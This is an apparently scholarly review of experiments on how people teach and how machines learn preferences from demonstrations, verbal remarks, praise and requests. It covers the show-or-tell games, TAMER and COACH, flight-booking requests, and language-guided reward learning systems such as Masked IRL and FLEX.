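Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had already found this pattern in a game with more finely graded values. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined the size of the gain or loss. For half of the players, a pink circle was worth eight to ten points and a turquoise one much less. The best possible total over ten rounds was 186 points. Again, some teachers saw the shapes and colours and others saw only the values. The final sample was 164 pairs, plus 111 people who played alone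 for comparison.

| Who played | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the values visible | 168 |
| Learner with demonstrations, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
| Learner with demonstrations, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| Learner with messages, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Learner with messages, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Alone, with no values and no teacher | 59 |

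On average, learners who got messages from teachers shown only the values scored no better than people without a teacher. Among teachers with a full view, about a quarter of the words referred to shapes or colours. Teachers who saw only the values relied on positions, numbers and what the learner had just done, as in "first one was -7". These remarks are accurate, but they describe objects that will not be in the same place next time.

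Demonstrations remained effective because a teacher who demonstrates needs to know only which objects are valuable. The learner sees which objects the teacher collects and can describe them using whatever features the learner has. A teacher who writes must first know or guess the learner's features. The same difficulty arises when a robot's features differ from its owner's.

With the shapes and colours visible, messages and demonstrations led to almost the same score, which seems to conflict with the later experiments. But a learner who knows only "circles are good", a rough version of this rule, already earns plenty of points, so people may have learned different things from the two despite the similar scores. Sumers and colleagues therefore estimated each learner's reward function from the last three rounds, with a method much like inverse reinforcement learning. The function could include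 19 features: four colours, three shapes and the 12 combinations. They assumed that learners choose a corner first and then decide about each object in it, and that most weights are near zero.

Learners who watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general. Only learners whose teachers could see and name the features gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Demonstrations conveyed more of the rule, but less exactly, which fits how the teachers behaved. A teacher who plays well collects every circle in a corner, and the learner sees a total of 18 points without knowing that two circles were worth eight each and one was worth two. A teacher who writes can say which circle matters most, but many mentioned other useful facts, such as that triangles are worthless, only late in the game or never. A pragmatic listener that took the first message as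 a complete list would have concluded that the other circles didn't count.

Sumers and colleagues suggest beginning with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting the details in words. The opposite order makes more sense if words are used to identify the relevant features and demonstrations are then used to determine their weights. The better order probably depends on whether the teacher and learner already share the features, since early descriptions may be wasted if they don't.

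### Demonstrations that only maximise the score

In the second of the 2023 experiments, 1,078 of the 1,430 demonstrations (75%) earned the highest score possible in that round, and the proportion did not differ significantly between conditions. Most people asked to teach by example played as well as they could, unlike the participants of Ho and colleagues, who walked back and forth over safe tiles to show that they were safe. The risk of losing points doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the teacher's own score did not count in the 2020 game. A teacher could have picked up a bad object as a warning, but most still played for the top score. The remaining demonstrations followed no clear teaching strategy.

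This is partly good news for inverse reinforcement learning, because its standard assumption that a person is just doing the task fits three quarters of these demonstrations, even though they were lessons. A robot that expected every movement to carry a deliberate hint would often have found hints where there were none, which Milli and Dragan rank as the more harmful mistake. But flawless play shows only which corner is best, not how much better it is than the others.

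The 75% may include people who were trying to teach, because with only eight seconds, collecting the five best objects may also have been the most informative thing to do. But if teachers did neglect better lessons, the experiments compare how people actually use language and demonstrations, and demonstrations might do better with teachers who had practised giving them. The comparison with unpractised teachers is more relevant for a household robot.

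### How many examples a sentence is worth

Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum, in *How many observations is one generic worth?*, tried to measure how many examples it takes to match the effect of one "generic", a general statement such as "Birds fly". Participants imagined they were scientists on a new planet, where a colleague introduced invented things such as "feps", a kind of bird. The colleague either said "Feps have white wings" or presented between one and four feps with white wings, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident. Participants then estimated the chance that another fep would have white wings.

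The sentence produced a stronger belief than one deliberate example did, and about as strong a belief as two or three. The sentence with one example was more convincing than the sentence alone. In a second experiment, the colleague also named the feature ("White wings") while presenting each example. One general statement then had about the same effect as two deliberate examples or three accidental ones. So part of the value of a sentence is that it picks out the feature, which two words spoken during a demonstration can also do.

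This rate holds for a single visible feature of a narrow category. Tessler and colleagues expect that a generalisation about all mammals would take more examples, and more varied ones. They also measured how strongly people believed the generalisation, not how reliable it was. If the colleague had been wrong about feps, the sentence would have misled people about as much as seeing two or three unrepresentative birds.

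### Codes invented from scratch

The language human teachers write in already has words for colours and shapes, so their success could come from this vocabulary rather than from any general advantage of describing over showing. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed the vocabulary by training pairs of neural networks that started without a common code.

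The task was a version of the mushroom game. Each colour had a value between −6 and 6, each shape had a value between −3 and 3, and the student network had to choose the best of three objects. The teacher network received the values but not the three objects. In the language condition, it sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, which initially had no meaning. In the demonstration condition, it selected two examples of choices it had made from other sets of objects. Each pair trained together for 128,000 games, and Yu and colleagues then tested it on value assignments that were not used in training.

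With three colours and three shapes, there are only 36 ways to assign the values, and demonstrations did better than symbol codes on new assignments because the codes had fitted the training games too closely. As the task grew to six colours and six shapes, demonstrations became steadily less effective, while the codes stayed almost as effective. Yu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because six colours and six shapes make 7,140 possible sets of three objects, so two examples cover a tiny part of the task, but the number of general facts such as "red is good" grows much more slowly.

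They also varied the teacher's competence, the share of all possible assignments it met in training. When this share fell to about 20%, students who relied on demonstrations did much worse, and when the teacher had the least training, they chose at random. Students who received symbols stayed well above chance even when the teacher had trained on 5% of the assignments. That teacher used only two messages, so each must have stood for something general. In a run with more training, one message mostly accompanied games in which green, squares and pentagons were valuable.

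These results suggest that describing has an advantage in complicated tasks even without a ready-made vocabulary. But each pair had 128,000 games to settle on a code, and no owner will practise that long with a robot. The "incompetent" teachers also lacked only experience of other games. They always received the correct values for the current one, unlike an owner who is unsure what they want. The advantage of demonstrations in easy tasks may be limited to partners without a common language, because people in the 2023 experiments did at least as well with messages even under the simplest rule.

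### Advice combined with experience

Outside a laboratory, learners can usually both be told things and find them out for themselves. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied the two together in ten simple video games whose rules and goals players had to discover. Each of the 120 participants played five games. One group of 40 had no help, another received a message from an earlier human player, and the third received a message from a computer model that had learned the game.

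Advice from a human player reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. In four of the games, warnings about dangers reduced deaths by 37% to 67% for both people and simulated players. Advice helped people least in games of fast reactions and precise control, where they also needed the skill to follow it.

About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a participant read that green blocks were dangerous, though they were harmless, and avoided them completely for the first three episodes. Other players touched green blocks about five times in the same period. Following bad advice can thus keep a learner from having the experience that would correct it. Similarly, a robot could follow its owner's outdated warning about a room, never enter it, and so never discover that the warning no longer applies.

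The computer model in this study combines the two sources with Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a candidate set of rules for the game, including what earns points and what counts as winning. E is the player's experience and L is the message. The term P(L | T) is a speaker model, like those in the previous sections. To calculate it, Colas and colleagues describe the candidate rules to a language model and take the probability that it then writes exactly this message. For example, "avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable under rules in which yellow kills the player. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that a language model doesn't reproduce human speakers accurately. The method needs only the message to be more probable under the better candidate than under the worse one.

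The model also learned faster with human advice, needing a median of 1.25 attempts instead of 2.5. But it learned better still from messages written by another copy of the model, even when that copy based its message on a human player's game. A lack of knowledge among the human players therefore doesn't explain the difference. People had written analogies such as "orange is like terminator", general strategies and remarks about their own confusion, which human readers used readily but which were harder for the model to interpret. A speaker model based on its own way of writing may therefore underestimate how much a person has said.

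Colas and colleagues also simulated a chain of ten learners, each of whom had only two lives in the game before writing advice for the next learner. Performance improved over the chain in every game that the first learner had not already mastered, though in two games later learners sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these two games had two good strategies, and a message describing one could discourage later learners from trying the other. Advice from several teachers might have prevented this.

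### Skills that people struggle to put into words

The advantage of language disappears in some physical tasks. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, taught 71 students to strike sharp flakes from a piece of flint, as early humans did. A skilled tutor gave them a five-minute lesson by gesture, speech or both, and a control group had no lesson.

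On average, 15% of the flakes were usable in the control group, 19% after speech, 27% after gestures and 30% after both. Speech alone was not significantly better than no lesson on any of four measures of skill, and it was significantly worse than gestures on all four. Adding speech to gestures made no significant difference either, but the groups were small (only 11 people received both), so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The students taught by speech still rated their instruction more highly than the control group did on two of three questions, so feeling better informed is evidently not a reliable sign of learning.

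An earlier experiment with 184 adults seems to contradict this. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015) compared five ways of passing the same skill along chains of people, and found that teaching, particularly with language, improved transmission, while imitation did not. But teaching with language in that study combined speech with gestures, and according to Cataldo and colleagues, it was not significantly better than teaching with gestures alone on any of the six measures. The two experiments are compatible if most of the benefit came from someone deliberately showing the learner what to do.

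Some preferences may be more like the skill of knapping flint than a rule about pink circles. Teachers in the show-or-tell games and the mushroom game could look up the correct values, had everyday words for colours and shapes, and had no reason to mislead their partner. The coffee robot's owner can easily name the laptop, but may recognise how close is too close, or how fast a full mug should move, only when they see it happen or guide the arm themselves. None of these games tested whether people can teach others this kind of preference in words.

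## Experiments in which machines learn from free talk, commands and praise

A machine needs a rule for working out what "good job" refers to, and other rules for interpreting "you should have gone left" and "pink is good". In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers and colleagues wrote such rules for whatever people chose to type, then tested them with live teachers.

They first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds of a game much like the show-or-tell games, in which every teacher sent messages. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. This time colour determined whether an object gained or lost points, and shape determined how many.

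### Splitting a remark into a sentiment and a target

The machine learner splits each message at its punctuation marks and extracts a sentiment and a target from each piece. The sentiment, ζ, is a number for how positive the words are, computed by an existing program built for social media posts. The target, f, is a list of numbers showing which features the words are about. To find the target, a classifier first decides whether the piece evaluates what the learner did, names something it should have done, or describes a feature.

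| Message | Kind | Target | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Features of the objects the learner just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | Features of the objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow | −16 |

The learner then looks for weights that would explain the sentiments:

ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

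This means the sentiment follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean f·w and variance σ². The numbers in f add up to 1, so f·w is the average weight of the features in question. Sumers and colleagues set σ² to ½ and started each weight with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, so each weight initially had a 95% chance of lying between about −10 and 10.

Suppose there are only two features, pink circles and pink squares, and the teacher says "Pink circles are good" with a sentiment of +10. The target is (1, 0), and the estimate for circles rises to

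25/(25 + ½) × 10 = 9.8

Its standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7, and the estimate for squares stays at 0. Now suppose that the teacher instead says "Good job", also at +10, after the learner has collected one of each. The target is (½, ½). The average of the two weights starts with a variance of 12.5, so both estimates rise to

12.5/(12.5 + ½) × 10 = 9.6

But each standard deviation falls only to 3.6, and the uncertainty about the difference between the two does not change, because the evidence shows that the pair was good but not which member made it so.

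If the teacher then adds "Pink squares are bad", scored at −10, the estimate for circles jumps to 27 because the regression still has to account for the praise, even though no object in the game is worth more than 10. The regression treats the warmth of the wording as a measurement in points, but people don't choose between "good" and "excellent" that carefully.

### What the learners scored

Sumers and colleagues compared this literal learner with two others. The pragmatic learner added two rules of thumb. If a message such as "pink circles" had no positive or negative words, it assigned the message a sentiment of +15, since people seldom mention a feature unless it is worth having. After each message, it also lowered its estimates for every feature the message didn't mention. The third learner was a small neural network that received the words, without their order, and a count of what the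 learner had collected. It had to learn how these two inputs related to the teacher's weights.

Another 148 people each taught one of the three machines. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over all ten rounds, including the early ones when the machine had learned almost nothing.

| Learner | Score with live teachers |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
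| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

Two crude assumptions about what people leave unsaid put the pragmatic learner about eight points ahead of the literal one, a statistically significant difference. The pragmatic learner came close to the human learners, who also saw their score after every round. But Sumers and colleagues chose the strength of these assumptions by trial and error for this game, and the second assumption would fail with the owner who thought the hot coffee too obvious to mention.

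When people taught people, 63% of the rounds contained evaluative messages, 34% descriptive ones and 6% imperative ones (some rounds contained more than one kind). Teachers mostly described features at first and turned to praise as the learners improved. In the sixth round, the learners did badly and the teachers went back to describing features.

To see what each kind of message contributed, Sumers and colleagues gave the machines messages of one kind at a time, drawn at random from all the teachers, and tested the machines on 100 new rounds. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with praise and criticism, and 31.7 with imperatives.

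These scores don't give a general ranking of the three kinds of message. Much of the lead of descriptions comes from the pragmatic learner's rules, since the literal learner scored only 40.6 with the same descriptions. An imperative such as "top left" makes the learner credit everything in that corner, including objects the teacher would have skipped. Testing on new layouts also favours descriptions over imperatives, as a long horizon does. Descriptions depend on colours and shapes, which both players could see. Teachers also chose their messages to suit the moment, and they tended to give praise once the learner was doing well. A random sample of praise therefore contains a lot of information about good rounds and less about how to escape from bad ones.

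### Praise that would send a dog in circles

The simplest way to use praise is to give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as reward. Whether this works depends on what people intend by it. They might use praise as an incentive, giving it so that a learner that maximizes praise ends up doing the right thing. Or they might use it to signal that an action was correct, and expect the learner to work out what they have in mind. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found a task in which these two uses call for different feedback.

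A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the house in the top right corner. A garden fills the four tiles at the bottom right, so the correct route is up, up, right, right. Suppose the owner gives +0.5 for each correct step and for leaving the garden, and −0.5 for each step onto a garden tile. A dog that goes up, up, right, down, down, left returns to its starting tile with four rewards and two punishments, a total of +1. If it maximizes total reward, it will repeat this loop for as long as it can and put off going home. The potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell can't cause this. Without discounting, the rewards it adds sum to zero around any loop.

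In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, and responded on a slider that ran from an electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them rewarded at least one loop. They had also said which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would find worthwhile, so in that sense they rewarded the loops knowingly. The loop above received an average of +1.20. A second version, with 80 people, ruled out the possibility that the first group had treated biscuits as incentives and words as signals. In this version, 36 of the 40 people who could only use shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits rewarded a loop, as did 35 of the 40 who could only scold and praise.

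People also meant different things by a reward. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so the dog could learn from them where it was allowed to walk but not which way to go. A learner that uses a speaker model fitted to one of these groups will misinterpret rewards from the other.

Ho and colleagues ran three more experiments to test whether teachers would correct the problem once they saw it happen. Each had 180 participants, and a real learning algorithm controlled the dog (or, in one experiment, a small boy). Learners that treated feedback as a signal about the intended route learned the whole task. Those that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but often went back and forth along it instead of going inside. Their teachers had ten simulated days to notice this, but praised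 the intermediate steps no less than the other learners' teachers did. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train.

The teachers could have avoided this by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing walking backwards or into the garden. In simulations, this strategy successfully trained every algorithm. People didn't use it, which is good evidence that they don't naturally think of praise as an incentive, at least with imaginary dogs and children. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found something similar for punishment. People expected a punishment that communicates but costs the recipient nothing to work as well as one that imposes a cost.

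A coffee robot could have the same problem. If its owner thanks it every time it turns away from the laptop, a robot trained to maximize thanks could learn to keep heading for the laptop and turning back.

### How TAMER and COACH read approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses a method called TAMER, which learns to predict how much approval the trainer will give each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the approval it could collect later, so it has no special reason to repeat a loop of actions that earns approval. The reasoning is that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences, so a robot that also considered them would count them twice.

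Approval also arrives late, because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. When actions follow each other quickly, TAMER therefore spreads each signal over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second. It does not learn from silence, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

Nine people trained Knox and Stone's program, TAMER, to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared an average of 66 lines. The best methods of the time that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they had learned nothing after 100 games. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, and so give less approval for the same action, but they did not test this.

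MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that whether people praise or criticise an action can depend on how the learner behaved before. They told people that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at a task, and showed it behaving accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the first step of that route averaged +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

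MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the long-run value of behaving as usual from state s. The advantage is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose the coffee robot can carry the mug over the laptop, close beside it or well clear of it, and these paths are worth 0, 6 and 10 to the owner. While the robot usually goes over the laptop, passing close beside it has an advantage of +6, and the owner says "better". Once the robot usually keeps well clear, passing close beside the laptop has an advantage of −4, and the owner complains. When the robot always keeps well clear, that path has an advantage of 0, and the owner stops praising it.

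If a robot treated these remarks as the reward itself, passing beside the laptop would have earned both +6 and −4, an average of +1. Keeping clear would earn no remarks once the robot did it reliably, so if silence counted as zero, the average for keeping clear would fall towards 0 and eventually below that of the worse path. The owner has been consistent throughout, but the robot would have mistaken remarks about its progress for the value of each path.

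MacGlashan and colleagues propose COACH, a method that makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. It does this without estimating a reward. When praise fades to zero, the behaviour stays as it is.

They compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that required combining earlier lessons. It could also unlearn. In one scenario, the trainer used a burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one small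 reward. The robot then moved forward, because the small reward had pulled its prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving. (The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which training strategies COACH could exploit.)

COACH provably converges to a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change would improve, if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that it can still behave suboptimally, whether people's feedback expresses the advantage, the reward or which action is right. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback.

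Real praise seems to lie somewhere between the advantage and a plain signal of correctness. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people taught a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of what the teachers did. If praise were only a signal of correctness, it would have stayed constant, and if it were the advantage, it would have vanished once the dog had mastered the route. Instead, it declined steadily but was still clearly positive after seven perfect days. Perhaps people keep praising a competent dog, or robot, out of politeness or to reassure it that nothing has changed.

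TAMER learns what the trainer approves of and COACH learns what to do, but neither recovers the weights that inverse reinforcement learning estimates, so neither shows how the owner would trade the laptop off against the table. But the advantage suggests a better speaker model for a learner that estimates those weights. Such a learner can interpret "good" as a comparison between what it just did and what it usually did at the time, much as Jeon and colleagues interpret praise as a comparison with the path the owner expected. The learner must then keep a record of its past habits, because a path that was called "good" last month may draw a complaint today.

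This interpretation also requires teachers to know how good the learner currently is, and they seem to. In a similar experiment with 37 people, the teachers' ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

People interpret praise in a similar way when they are the learners. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, if they believed the teacher already knew their ability. Praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher didn't expect much.

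### Requests as evidence of lasting preferences

With a request, the learner has to decide how much of the wording reflects a lasting preference and how much merely picks out an option. For this, Lin and colleagues combined two speaker models:

P(u | w, M) = α P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | w)

Here u is the utterance and M is the set of flights on offer. The first term is the probability that a speaker who only wants the assistant to book the best of these flights would say u. The second is the probability that a speaker describing their preferences, without regard to the flights on offer, would say u. α measures how nearsighted the speaker is, much like 1/H in the mushroom model. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5.

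In one experiment, pairs of people played a flight-booking game and produced 2,568 utterances. One player, the customer, received weights for eight features, such as the airline, price and number of stops, and asked for the best of three flights. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either guess which one the customer wanted or ask for another request. Both players lost points for a wrong guess, so the customer benefited from saying things that would still be useful later. Some customers stated a general preference ("anything but american"), while others only identified a flight in the current round ("i like the flight that is $64").

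After each request, Lin and colleagues used the learner's estimated weights to choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, and measured how often the choice was the best one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Learner | Best flight picked |
|---|---|
| Uses only the flight the request refers to | 52.8% |
| Uses only what the words reveal about preferences | 57.8% |
| Uses both | 59.1% |
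| Knows three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

The first learner applies inverse reinforcement learning to the choice that the request implies, and ignores how the customer phrased it. Adding the phrasing improved performance by 6.3 percentage points. Adding the choice to a learner that used only the phrasing improved performance by just 1.3 points, though this gain was also statistically significant.

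Words helped most at the start of a game, because people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. As the game went on, people kept mentioning the same features, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight, so the choices became relatively more useful. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern with demonstrations and comparisons.

A learner that always knew which of the two readings would work better for each request would have scored 62.9%, so judging how nearsighted each remark is could improve the score. This is hard to judge, since a remark like "I like the cheap jetblue flight" may express a fondness for JetBlue or only identify one of two cheap flights. The results may also somewhat overstate the learner's ability, because the test used the 91 games in which the players had scored highest and presumably understood each other best. The customers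 were also reading their preferences off a screen.

### Language models as parsers

The systems of Sumers and Lin each worked only in a single, small setting. Sumers's relied on a list of words for colours and shapes, and Lin's on models trained with thousands of utterances from the same booking game. Large language models make much of this preparation unnecessary. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), for example, used one to turn the customers' descriptions from the flight game into lists of the features that mattered, with little work on the prompt.

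The steps after parsing can stay much the same. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to estimate which features a remark concerns and how far it should shift the estimated preferences. These two estimates are similar to the target and the sentiment, and a single formula combines them with evidence from the person's physical corrections. In simulated driving and a robotic manipulation task, this reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using the corrections alone or combining them with the remarks by simpler rules.

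A language model can also consider why somebody made a remark. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, who may say things like "that scared me, it's too fast!" Turning such remarks directly into rules, such as always moving slowly towards the user, often produced logical errors or missed what the user meant. The system therefore first interprets the remark using clinical knowledge about the user's needs, then writes rules for the different stages of the task in a form that people can read and check. In a study with ten people, talking to the system took significantly less physical and mental effort than answering a series of comparisons. This result does not show that the system interpreted their remarks correctly.

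*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) softens the pragmatic learner's rule about unmentioned features. The person watches one path and says how it should change, for instance by keeping a different distance from the stove. The learner assumes that this change would probably please the person more than the others they could have asked for. It infers that the stove was the priority, but not that the person is indifferent to everything else. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections at an earlier step, to specify the features themselves, so the owner who dislikes motor noise doesn't have to rely on a designer having thought of it.

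Other researchers propose dropping numerical rewards. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that engineers reduced feedback to a single number because older algorithms could use nothing else, and that language models can learn from the words directly. The regression's absurd estimate of 27 for a pink circle is an example of the errors this reduction can cause. But a learner without a reward function has no reward weights that people can inspect or transfer to a different robot. This matters more for a robot that has to plan new movements around a laptop than for a chatbot.

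Unlike the laboratory games, chatbots receive a huge supply of remarks that nobody asked for, because users complain, rephrase and say thank you during ordinary conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such remarks in two large collections of conversations, and tested whether a model improves if it learns from their content as well as from whether they are positive or negative. The content helped on a set of short questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

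Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer. The training method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) handles this problem fairly well. When a user receives an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, the method barely changes the model.

A second difficulty is that a strong model may already be able to improve its answer without feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model rewrote answers with or without seeing the user's feedback, and the versions written without it were better overall. However, feedback made the model more likely to change the substance of an answer rather than its style. An answer can be better by general standards and still miss what the user was asking for, so overall quality is a poor test of whether a model has learned anything about that user.

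## Robot experiments that add words to demonstrations

People can name the laptop but seldom give a distance, so some recent robot systems use words to learn which features matter and demonstrations to learn how much they matter.

Earlier work also turned commands into reward functions. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015), MacGlashan and others trained a program on commands paired with demonstrations. Previous systems had translated commands into sequences of actions, which fail when the furniture is moved. A reward function still applies after the move, and a robot with different movements can use it too. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues trained a neural network that takes a command and a view of the scene and returns a reward. Hwang and colleagues use a version of this method as the baseline for their own system, Masked IRL. The baseline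 treats the command as one more input and has to learn from the demonstrations how each phrase relates to each object, so it needs many demonstrations and works badly when the command is vague.

### Teaching a reward function what to ignore

Masked IRL describes each moment of the coffee task with 19 numbers, 12 for the position and rotation of the robot's hand and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. With only a few demonstrations, a neural network can easily pick up an accidental pattern, or spurious correlation. If the person happened to sit on the left whenever the owner avoided the laptop, the learned reward may depend on where the person sits.

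To prevent it, Hwang and colleagues give a language model the owner's sentence and a description of the 19 variables. The model returns a mask, m, with a 1 for each variable that matters to the sentence and a 0 for each one that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop. The training then minimises

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ L_mask(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The first term is the usual one, which is low when the demonstrated paths are probable under the noisy-choice formula. The second is the average over the demonstrations of

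Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here r(s | ℓ) is the reward of state s given the sentence ℓ, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to variable j. If the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, and shifting that position changes the reward from 2.0 to 2.6, the penalty grows by 0.6. If the mask marks the position as relevant, the factor (1 − m_j) is zero and the change adds no penalty. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the demonstrations.

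In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 40 preferences, adjusted it to 30 new ones, and checked how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen paths. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

A simpler way to use the mask is to set the irrelevant variables to zero before the network receives them. This also beat the baseline when the masks were perfect, but it did badly with masks from the language model, and the gap widened as demonstrations accumulated. If the mask wrongly deletes the laptop's position, the network can't calculate the distance to the laptop, however many demonstrations show the owner avoiding it. Similarly, no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Under the penalty, the network can still use the laptop's position if doing so improves the fit to the demonstrations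 by more than the penalty.

Hwang and colleagues also tried commands that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). They gave a language model the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to complete the command to explain how the paths differed. The six possible preferences were to stay close to or far from each of three objects. The model's suggestions, 1.12 per command on average, included the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. The demonstrations seem to have supplied much of the missing information, since a model that ignored them and made one guess would be right about 42% of the time overall (a third of the time for a missing object and half the time for a missing relation).

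The completed commands also led to better masks:

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified with the demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Precision is the share of variables marked as relevant that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant variables that the mask includes, and F1 combines the two. Given a vague command, the model marks too many variables. Even with a clear command, about a fifth of the variables it marks are irrelevant, which is another reason not to treat the mask as final. On new preferences, the full system's success rate was 21.4% higher than that of the baseline with vague commands. This figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers trained on the clarifications from the most accurate of five attempts.

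Two experts guided a real robot arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The test measured regret, the true reward lost by taking the path with the highest learned reward. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than the baseline's when the language model supplied the masks, and 59.4% lower when the masks were perfect.

The penalty trains the robot to ignore whatever the command leaves out. An owner might think it too obvious to mention that hot coffee shouldn't pass their face. The mask would then mark the face as irrelevant, and the robot would discount the demonstrations that avoided it. The experiments could not reveal this weakness because no simulated owner left out something obvious. Their commands came from the same preset weights that the researchers used for scoring.

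### Correcting the list of features

Masked IRL selects from variables that somebody has already listed. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) add new features to the list. Their system, ALGAE, alternates between a language model that proposes a missing feature and inverse reinforcement learning that finds the weights. ALGAE cannot remove features, so after a few corrections the list fills up with features that are no longer needed.

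FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, makes three kinds of edit. For example, the owner might say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

- *Add.* A language model checks whether the current features already cover the remark. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
- *Generalise.* The model writes down the likely intention behind the remark and widens any feature that the intention covers, here from the laptop to all electronics.
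- *Mask.* The model goes through the features one by one and removes those that don't matter, such as distance to a bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid, in seven scenarios that each called for a different combination of edits. For instance, the robot had to keep away from a stove and a kettle after the correction "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes them, and with a single request to the same language model (GPT-4o) to rewrite the whole list. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

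| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

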